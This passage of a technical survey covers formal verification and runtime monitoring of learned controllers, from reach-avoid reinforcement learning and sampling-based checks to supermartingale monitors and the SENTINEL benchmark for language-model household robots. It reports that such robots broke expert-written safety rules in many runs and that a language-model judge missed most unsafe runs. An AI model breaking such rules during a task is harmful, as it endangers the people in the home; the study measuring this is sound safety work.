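| Running robot | Yes | not given | 44% | 80% |

On the pendulum, RC-PPO and RAPCPO had similar success rates and costs. Because RC-PPO learned more slowly on other tasks, Pan and colleagues gave it twice as much training for their cost comparisons. For the wheeled robot, RAPCPO's average cost was 62, compared with 108 for RC-PPO and 236 for PPO with a fixed weight. Two methods that limit cost, Sauté and CPPO, averaged 74 and 97, but they reached the target much less often, which makes their low costs less meaningful.

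With q = 0, the hopping robot hardly moved, which kept the cost low. Values from 0.1 to 0.7 gave high success rates at moderate cost. From 0.8 upwards, the cost rose sharply while the success rate barely improved.

These success rates are averages, so they can't show that the robot succeeds with probability q from each state where that is possible. The requirement is also weak, since q = 0.5 allows half the runs to fail.

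### When the current state is not enough

RAPCPO's controller chooses its actions from the current state alone. In a finite system, such a controller is good enough if the only aim is to maximise the probability of safe arrival. Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026) show in *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach—Avoid Problems* that this is no longer true if there is a separate limit on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state.

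In their example, a system can either wait, which changes nothing, or try to reach the target. In one version, each try reaches the target with probability 0.09, enters an unsafe state with probability 0.01, and otherwise returns to the start. The probability of ever becoming unsafe must not exceed 0.09.

A controller that keeps trying reaches the target with probability 0.9 and becomes unsafe with probability 0.1, which is over the limit. Trying only half the time doesn't help, because a controller that uses the same rule at every step will still eventually leave the start, with the same probabilities of each outcome. The only such controller that stays within the limit never tries, so it never reaches the target.

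A controller that can count does far better. If it stops after 21 tries, it reaches the target with probability 0.80 and becomes unsafe with probability 0.089. Omidi and colleagues instead use a lottery at the start, in which the controller decides with probability 0.9 to keep trying and otherwise to wait forever. It then reaches the target with probability 0.81 and becomes unsafe with probability 0.09, which is exactly the limit. With other numbers in the same example, the lottery's advantage can be as close to 1 as we like.

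The lottery meets the limit only on average. When it selects trying, the risk in that run is 0.1. Whether this is acceptable depends on whether the limit applies to a fleet of machines as a whole or to each machine.

The same thing can happen when cost is the objective. Suppose each try costs 1, waiting is free, and the system has to reach the target with probability at least 0.5. A controller that sees only the current state needs 10 tries on average, because any such controller that ever tries will keep trying until it leaves the start. A single lottery at the start, with probability 5/9 of trying until the system leaves and 4/9 of never trying, meets the requirement with an average of 5.6 tries.

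Omidi and colleagues compute the best lottery by linear programming and prove that it is optimal. Their method applies to finite systems with known transition probabilities and assumes that the system never leaves the target or the unsafe set after entering it.

### Constraints written in logic

The constraint can also be a formula. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) maximise a reward subject to a formula in PCTL, a probabilistic version of CTL. One of their examples requires the system to reach a goal and avoid a pit with probability at least 0.5. They use the reward to represent the task and the formula to set rules for how to carry it out. For instance, a care robot might get a higher reward for finishing its morning tasks quickly, while the formula requires it to give medication after breakfast.

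Their algorithm repeatedly improves the controller, taking the formula into account each time. They prove that it reaches a local optimum, so a better controller that also satisfies the formula may exist. They also consider only controllers that always take the same action in the same state, which rules out both the lottery and the controller that stops after 21 tries.

*One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) introduced GenZ-LTL, which had the highest success rates in SpecRLBench. The method breaks an LTL formula into a series of steps, each with something to reach and something to avoid. Only avoidance is a constraint, while reaching the next goal earns a reward. The paper treats them differently because breaking an avoidance rule makes the formula impossible to satisfy, whatever happens afterwards. After a delay, the formula can still be satisfied, and the program can switch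 to another goal if the current one takes too long.

A robot that stands still in a safe place satisfies the avoidance constraint, so whether it reaches the target depends on how well training maximises the reward. Safety isn't proven either. Ideally, the constraint would apply to every starting state from which the robot can stay safe, but those states are unknown. In practice, training constrains an average over sampled states and goals.

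### Checking a learned reach set by sampling

The value functions in this section all divide states into those from which the controller should succeed and those from which it may fail. A network learns the boundary, so the boundary may be wrong. *From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) uses simulations to check a learned set of states from which the controller should succeed in a drone race, where one drone has to overtake another safely before a gate. The system has 12 state variables, too many to cover with a fine grid.

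They construct a cautious set in advance. They simulate pairs of runs that start close together and use the same actions, and record the largest gap within any pair at each step. A state belongs to the set only if its simulated run would still succeed with a margin based on these gaps.

During the race, the program tries to extend this set near the drone's current state:

1. It places a ball around the nearest point on the boundary of the cautious set.
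2. It simulates the learned controller from random states in the ball.
3. If any run fails, it shrinks the ball to exclude the failures and repeats the test with new samples.
4. If every run succeeds, it accepts the ball.

The number of samples comes from a general result called scenario optimisation. To show with confidence 1 − β that at most a fraction ε of cases fail, it is enough to have

N ≥ (2/ε)·(ln(1/β) + d),

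where d is the number of quantities to fit. For ε = 0.1, β = 0.001 and d = 1, this gives about 158 samples.

With 99.9% confidence, the controller fails from at most 10% of an accepted ball. This guarantee is much weaker than a proof for every state. If the controller fails from 1% of the ball, 158 random samples all miss the failing part about 20% of the time.

The 10% also refers to states drawn at random for the test. A drone in a race doesn't visit states at random, and its controller could repeatedly steer it into bad states. Smith and colleagues state this limit and leave a guarantee for the whole process of shrinking and retesting to future work.

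The guarantee for the cautious set has another gap. It requires the recorded limits to hold at all steps of a run simultaneously, but 158 samples support the stated 10% only for each step separately. For the 30 steps in the simulations, the same formula would require about 740 samples.

In 500 simulated races, the full system won safely more often than the other controllers tested. It uses the learned controller inside the checked sets and a backup controller that plans with a model outside them. The backup has no guarantee there, and it was active in 38% of steps in the timing test. Computation took an average of 126 milliseconds per step, longer than the 100 milliseconds within which the drone needs each new action.

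## What does a passed check leave unproved?

A passed check proves that one formula holds in one model. The formula may not express what the engineer wanted, and the machine may behave differently from the model. The verifier uses only the formula and the model, so it can't detect either problem.

### Formulas that ask for too little or too much

A car can satisfy AF(p > 0.45) even if it arrives after a million steps, rolls back immediately after arriving, or damages its engine on the way. A deadline, a reach-and-stay formula and a reach-avoid formula would respectively exclude these outcomes, but only if the engineer remembers to include them.

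Jin and colleagues' safety formula for B2 doesn't require the system to reach the target, so AF(target) must also be proved. Together, the two proofs establish A(safe U target), but only if they concern the same controller.

A formula can also demand too much. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SENTINEL*, test household robots controlled by language models against rules that experts wrote in temporal logic. One rule in English is that an unplugged appliance must be off until someone plugs it in again. The formula is

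G(unplugged → (off U plugged in)).

The operator U requires its second part to happen, so the formula is false if someone unplugs a toaster for good, though the English rule doesn't require this. The toaster rule and the B2 formula also differ on whether "until" means that the awaited event will occur.

Zhan and colleagues also had language models translate the English rules into LTL, and tested whether each formula was logically equivalent to the experts' version. DeepSeek-V3.1 did best, with 84.5% equivalent, compared with 76.4% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 71.4% for GPT-5.5. These three models made no syntax errors, so a verifier would have accepted the wrong formulas too. Rules with a condition, such as "if the stove is on, no paper may be near it", were harder than plain prohibitions.

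### When a program rewrites the specification

A specification can be correct but too coarse to learn from. AutoSpec, a program that Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, introduced, rewrites such specifications automatically. It represents a task as a graph in which each arrow is a small reach-avoid task: get from one region to another without leaving a safe set. If the controller for an arrow succeeds too rarely, AutoSpec examines recorded runs and tries up to four changes:

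- It shrinks the target region to the part that runs have reached, and removes places where runs failed from the safe set.
- It adds a waypoint halfway.
- It keeps only the starting states from which runs tend to succeed.
- It looks for a detour through another region of the graph.

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that any run that satisfies the new specification also satisfies the old one. They tested the changes separately in a simulated building with several rooms.

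| Problem | Change | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal region contains a trap | Shrink the goal region | 15% | 85% |
| The shortest route is dangerous | Shrink the safe set | 30% | 75% |
| The route is too long to learn at once | Add a waypoint | 20% | 90% |
| Some starting states are hopeless | Drop those states | 40% | 80% |

In randomly generated buildings with 100 rooms, success rose from about 20% to about 60%. These rates are estimates from 1,000 simulated runs per arrow, and none reached the researchers' 99% threshold. With a different learning algorithm, which spread its exploration over the whole graph, some arrows had no successful runs for AutoSpec to learn from, so it could not refine them.

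The last row of the table shows a limit of the theorem. Each run that satisfies the new specification also satisfies the old one, but if the program drops states from the initial set, fewer runs have to satisfy the new one. This weakens the claim for AF(target), which must hold from every initial state.

AutoSpec also can't find a requirement that the engineer forgot. If the specification doesn't mention an obstacle, a run that crashes through it and reaches the target counts as a success, and AutoSpec may use that run as a guide. It can't repair the toaster rule either, because its changes only make the conditions on a run stricter.

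### A hill that is steeper than the model

Even when the formula is right, the proof applies only to the equations in the model. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a small change in the environment invalidates a certificate. A robot starts at distance 10 from its target and stops when the distance is 1 or less. In the model, it moves 0.01 forward with probability 3/4 at each step and otherwise slips back by 0.01. The distance falls by 0.005 per step on average, so it is a ranking supermartingale, and the robot arrives with probability 1.

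The real hill slopes between distances 7 and 3, most steeply at 5, and the slope makes slipping more likely.

| Probability of slipping at the steepest point | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0.25, as in the model | The robot arrives after 1,800 steps on average |
| 0.35 | It arrives after at most 3,000 steps on average |
| 0.75 | It arrives with probability 1, but after more than 10⁴⁵ steps on average |
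| 1 | It never arrives |

The certificate's condition, an average fall of 0.005 per step, fails in the last three rows. In the second row, the distance still falls by an average of at least 0.003 per step, so the same function with a smaller ε proves that the target is reached. In the third row, the requirement "reached with probability 1" holds but is useless.

The proof also covers only the declared initial set. For example, Ivanov and colleagues' proof for the mountain car doesn't cover a car that is already moving at the start.

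Discrete time causes more trouble for safety than for arrival. A car travelling at 40 m/s moves 4 metres in a step of 0.1 seconds. If an obstacle is 2 metres deep, the car can be in front of it at one step and beyond it at the next, so AG(safe) can hold in the model while the real car crashes. AF(target) doesn't have this weakness, because if the equations correctly predict that the car is in the target at some step, the real car is there at that moment.

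Proofs about neural networks usually treat their calculations as exact, but a deployed network rounds every result. In Mandal and colleagues' docking proof, V has to fall by only 0.0000001 per step. Single-precision numbers, a common format for neural networks, are about 0.00000012 apart just above 1 and about 0.00000095 apart near 10. If rounding changes the spacecraft's thrust enough to raise V at the next state by a similar amount, the proof may no longer apply. V probably falls by much more than the minimum in most states, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. Requiring a larger fall would leave room for rounding errors.

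### When the controller sees the wrong state

Most of the proofs in the earlier sections assume that the controller knows the exact state. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) drops this assumption. It models the sensing error as the choice of an opponent, who can pick any error up to a fixed bound at every moment. It then works backwards from the failure states to compute the states from which this opponent can force a failure within a time limit.

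In Lin and colleagues' first case, an aircraft taxis at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centre line. A neural network estimates its position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula uses these estimates to steer. Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on simulated images, then set the bound to cover a chosen share of them. For bounds covering up to 99.68% of the observed errors, they could prove that the aircraft stays on the runway for 20 seconds.

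The proof does not cover the remaining 0.32% of images, or about one in 300. The 99.68% is a rate per image, not the probability of a safe run. If the camera takes ten images per second, 20 seconds of taxiing uses 200 images. If the errors were independent, the chance that all 200 stayed within the bound would be 0.9968^200, or about 53%. A single large error will rarely push the aircraft off the runway, though, because the analysis assumes the worst possible error at every moment.

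The same calculation can improve the controller. The original steering formula was no longer safe at 99.7% coverage, but Lin and colleagues found other values for its two parameters that made it safe.

Their second case is a rover that drives in the dark at 1 m/s. Its position error can grow by 0.1 metres per second along each axis until it switches on its headlights, which use a lot of energy. The researchers compared their exact calculation for one controller with random testing, which used 10,000 simulated runs from each state on a grid. Random testing missed many unsafe states because errors drawn at random rarely combine in the most harmful way. The researchers used the exact results to derive a rule that switches on the lights only when safety requires it.

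Both proofs are about avoiding failure for a limited time, but sensing errors can also prevent arrival without causing an accident. After five seconds of darkness, the rover's position estimate may be wrong by half a metre along each axis. If the rover stops as soon as its estimated position is in the target, it may remain just outside it forever, which satisfies AG(safe) but violates AF(target).

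### Watching the certificate while the system runs

One response to these gaps is to keep checking after deployment with a monitor, a program that observes the running system and raises an alarm when something goes wrong. A monitor that checks only whether the system has reached the target can confirm arrival but can never rule out a later arrival, because no finite run can violate a liveness property. Giacobbe and colleagues note that ordinary monitors are limited to safety properties for this reason.

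With a certificate, the monitor can check a safety property: V falls by at least ε at every step until the system reaches the target. In a deterministic system, it can detect any violation from two successive states. Because V has a lower bound, a run that never reaches the target must eventually violate this condition, but for the docking certificate that could take many millions of steps.

If no alarm has gone off, that doesn't prove the system will reach the target, because the rule may fail at a state the system hasn't visited yet. An alarm doesn't prove that the system will miss it either, since V can rise once and the system may still get there.

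Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, built a monitor for barrier certificates, which prove safety but not that the system reaches its target. At each step, the monitor computes a region that contains every state the system could reach in the near future, whatever the controller does within known limits. If this region touches an unsafe state, the monitor checks the certificate's conditions on the part of the barrier inside the region. If the check fails, a backup controller can take over.

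They tested it on one satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a 0.1-second control step. For comparison, they also tried to check four certificates over the whole state space in advance.

| Certificate network | Result of the advance check | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 neurons | valid | 50 s |
| 4 layers of 8 neurons | valid | 253 s |
| 8 layers of 16 neurons | no result | over 2 hours |
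| 16 layers of 16 neurons | invalid | 6 s |

The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even when it looked 200 steps ahead. It found violations of the eight-layer certificate, which the advance check had failed to settle in two hours. For each of the two larger networks, it detected violations in 5 of 323 runs when it looked 40 steps ahead and in about half the runs when it looked 200 steps ahead.

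This monitor predicts the future with the same equations as an ordinary proof. Each new observation corrects the prediction's starting point, but if the equations are wrong, the prediction for the next 20 seconds can still be wrong. Henzinger and colleagues also warn that the backup may act too late if the system is already close to the barrier.

### Betting against a certificate

Random disturbances make monitoring harder because V only has to fall on average, so one slip by the hill robot doesn't prove the certificate wrong. Giacobbe and colleagues therefore have the monitor bet imaginary money that the certificate is wrong. For the robot, a slip scores 3/4 and a forward step scores −1/4. If the slip probability is 1/4, as in the model, the average score is zero.

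The monitor starts with 1 unit of money and stakes a fraction of it at each step. With a stake of one half, a slip multiplies its money by 1 + ½ × ¾ = 1.375, and a forward step multiplies it by 1 − ½ × ¼ = 0.875. If the model is right, the average factor is

0.25 × 1.375 + 0.75 × 0.875 = 1,

so the monitor can't expect to gain. A theorem known as Ville's inequality then says that its money ever reaches 20 with probability at most 1/20. The monitor raises an alarm at 20, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, however long it runs. If the real slip probability is one half, its money typically grows by nearly 10% per step and reaches 20 after about 32 steps.

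The full method chooses the stakes from past scores. It can weight them all equally, or give more weight to recent scores or to scores from nearby states. Giacobbe and colleagues tested it on systems whose behaviour they had changed after certification. The table shows some of the results, with 50 runs each. The last system in the table is a linear controller whose output they weakened.

| System and change | Observations that violate the condition | Alarms, equal weights | Alarms, more weight on nearby states |
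|---|---|---|---|
| Building, 12% heating loss | 38% | 0 | 50 |
| Water tanks, burst probability 0.35 | 5.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Water tanks, burst probability 0.45 | 11% | 0 | 34 |
| Linear controller, 5% weaker | 100% | 19 | 16 |
| Linear controller, 20% weaker | 100% | 50 | 50 |

The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that a certificate still holds. When the controller was weakened by 5%, every observation violated the condition, yet most runs ended without an alarm. The number of observations needed to guarantee detection grows with the inverse square of the violation's size, so a violation a quarter as large needs about 16 times as many.

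The researchers also changed the dynamics for 16 learned controllers with certificates from Badings and colleagues' work. The monitor that favoured nearby states raised an alarm in 43% of runs when it checked only that the certificate's expected value did not rise. The other two versions did so in about 11%.

An alarm is evidence that the certificate's condition has failed, not that the target is out of reach. The hill robot with a slip probability of 0.35 can trigger an alarm even though it reaches the target with probability 1, and fairly soon. After an alarm, an engineer can no longer rely on the proof and must check whether the property still holds. Both monitors also read the state directly, so sensing errors can make their results wrong.

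### How the cost grows with size

Allowing for sensing errors makes large systems even harder to check. In Lin and colleagues' rover study, the controller's state has only three variables, two for position and one for heading. Because the sensing error grows with time, they included time as a fourth dimension in their grid. With 100 points per dimension, the grid had 100 million points, and bounding the neural network's output over it took about 30 minutes on a graphics processor. At the same resolution, adding one state variable would multiply the computing time by 100, to about 50 hours, and adding two would raise it to nearly seven months.

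Following sets of states through time avoids the full grid, but the approximation errors accumulate. Lin and colleagues compared their method with NNV 2.0, an existing tool that works this way, on a simpler rover task with one obstacle. Both tools had to find the states from which a collision is possible. NNV's region was 1.9 times as large as theirs for a horizon of half a second and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds. With a larger region, the tool fails to prove safety for more states that may well be safe. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while their method took under half a minute on a graphics processor.

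All of these tests ask only for avoidance, not for arrival.

### Agents without equations of motion

No one can write down equations that predict the next action of a robot controlled by a language model, and the same prompt can produce different actions in the same situation. Zhan and colleagues therefore run the robot several times in a simulator, merge the runs into a tree that branches where they differ, and check CTL formulas on this tree.

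In SENTINEL, AF(target) is true if every branch of the tree eventually reaches the target. A branch that ends before reaching it makes AF(target) false, even though a longer run might have succeeded. In practice, "eventually" means "before the recording ends". The same is true for rules such as "if the oven is on, it must eventually be turned off". A robot that leaves the oven on for hours before turning it off satisfies this rule if the recording is long enough. "Within ten minutes" would be a better rule, but Zhan and colleagues say that current household simulators don't track time accurately enough to check it.

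Nine systems were tested on household tasks, with five runs per task. The table shows the share of runs that broke no safety rule, the share that completed the task, and the share that did both.

| Model | Safe | Completed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B, with camera images | 77.3% | 30.5% | 15.6% |
| GPT-5, with camera images | 67.8% | 54.8% | 42.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.3% | 67.8% | 51.7% |
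| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.0% | 60.2% | 41.2% |

Gemma was the safest of the nine but also completed the fewest tasks. A robot that does little has few chances to break a rule, as with the car parked in the valley.

The formal check was still more useful than having a language model judge the recorded runs. Claude Opus 4.7 missed or misidentified the problem in nearly 83% of the unsafe ones. When Zhan and colleagues gave the robot feedback and let it try again, counterexamples from the formal check raised the share of safe runs by 10.8 percentage points, compared with 5.2 for the language model's comments.

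A passed check covers only the sampled runs, and Zhan and colleagues state that it gives no formal guarantee. A robot that fails one run in five on average will still succeed in all five sampled runs about a third of the time. Five successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45%, at 95% confidence. This calculation assumes that every run comes from the same fixed process, but a language model's behaviour can change with the prompt, its settings or an update by the provider.

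An agent that writes its plan as a program supplies a kind of model. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks AF and other CTL formulas on such plans before any step runs. These checks cover the order of the planned steps but not whether the steps have the intended effect.
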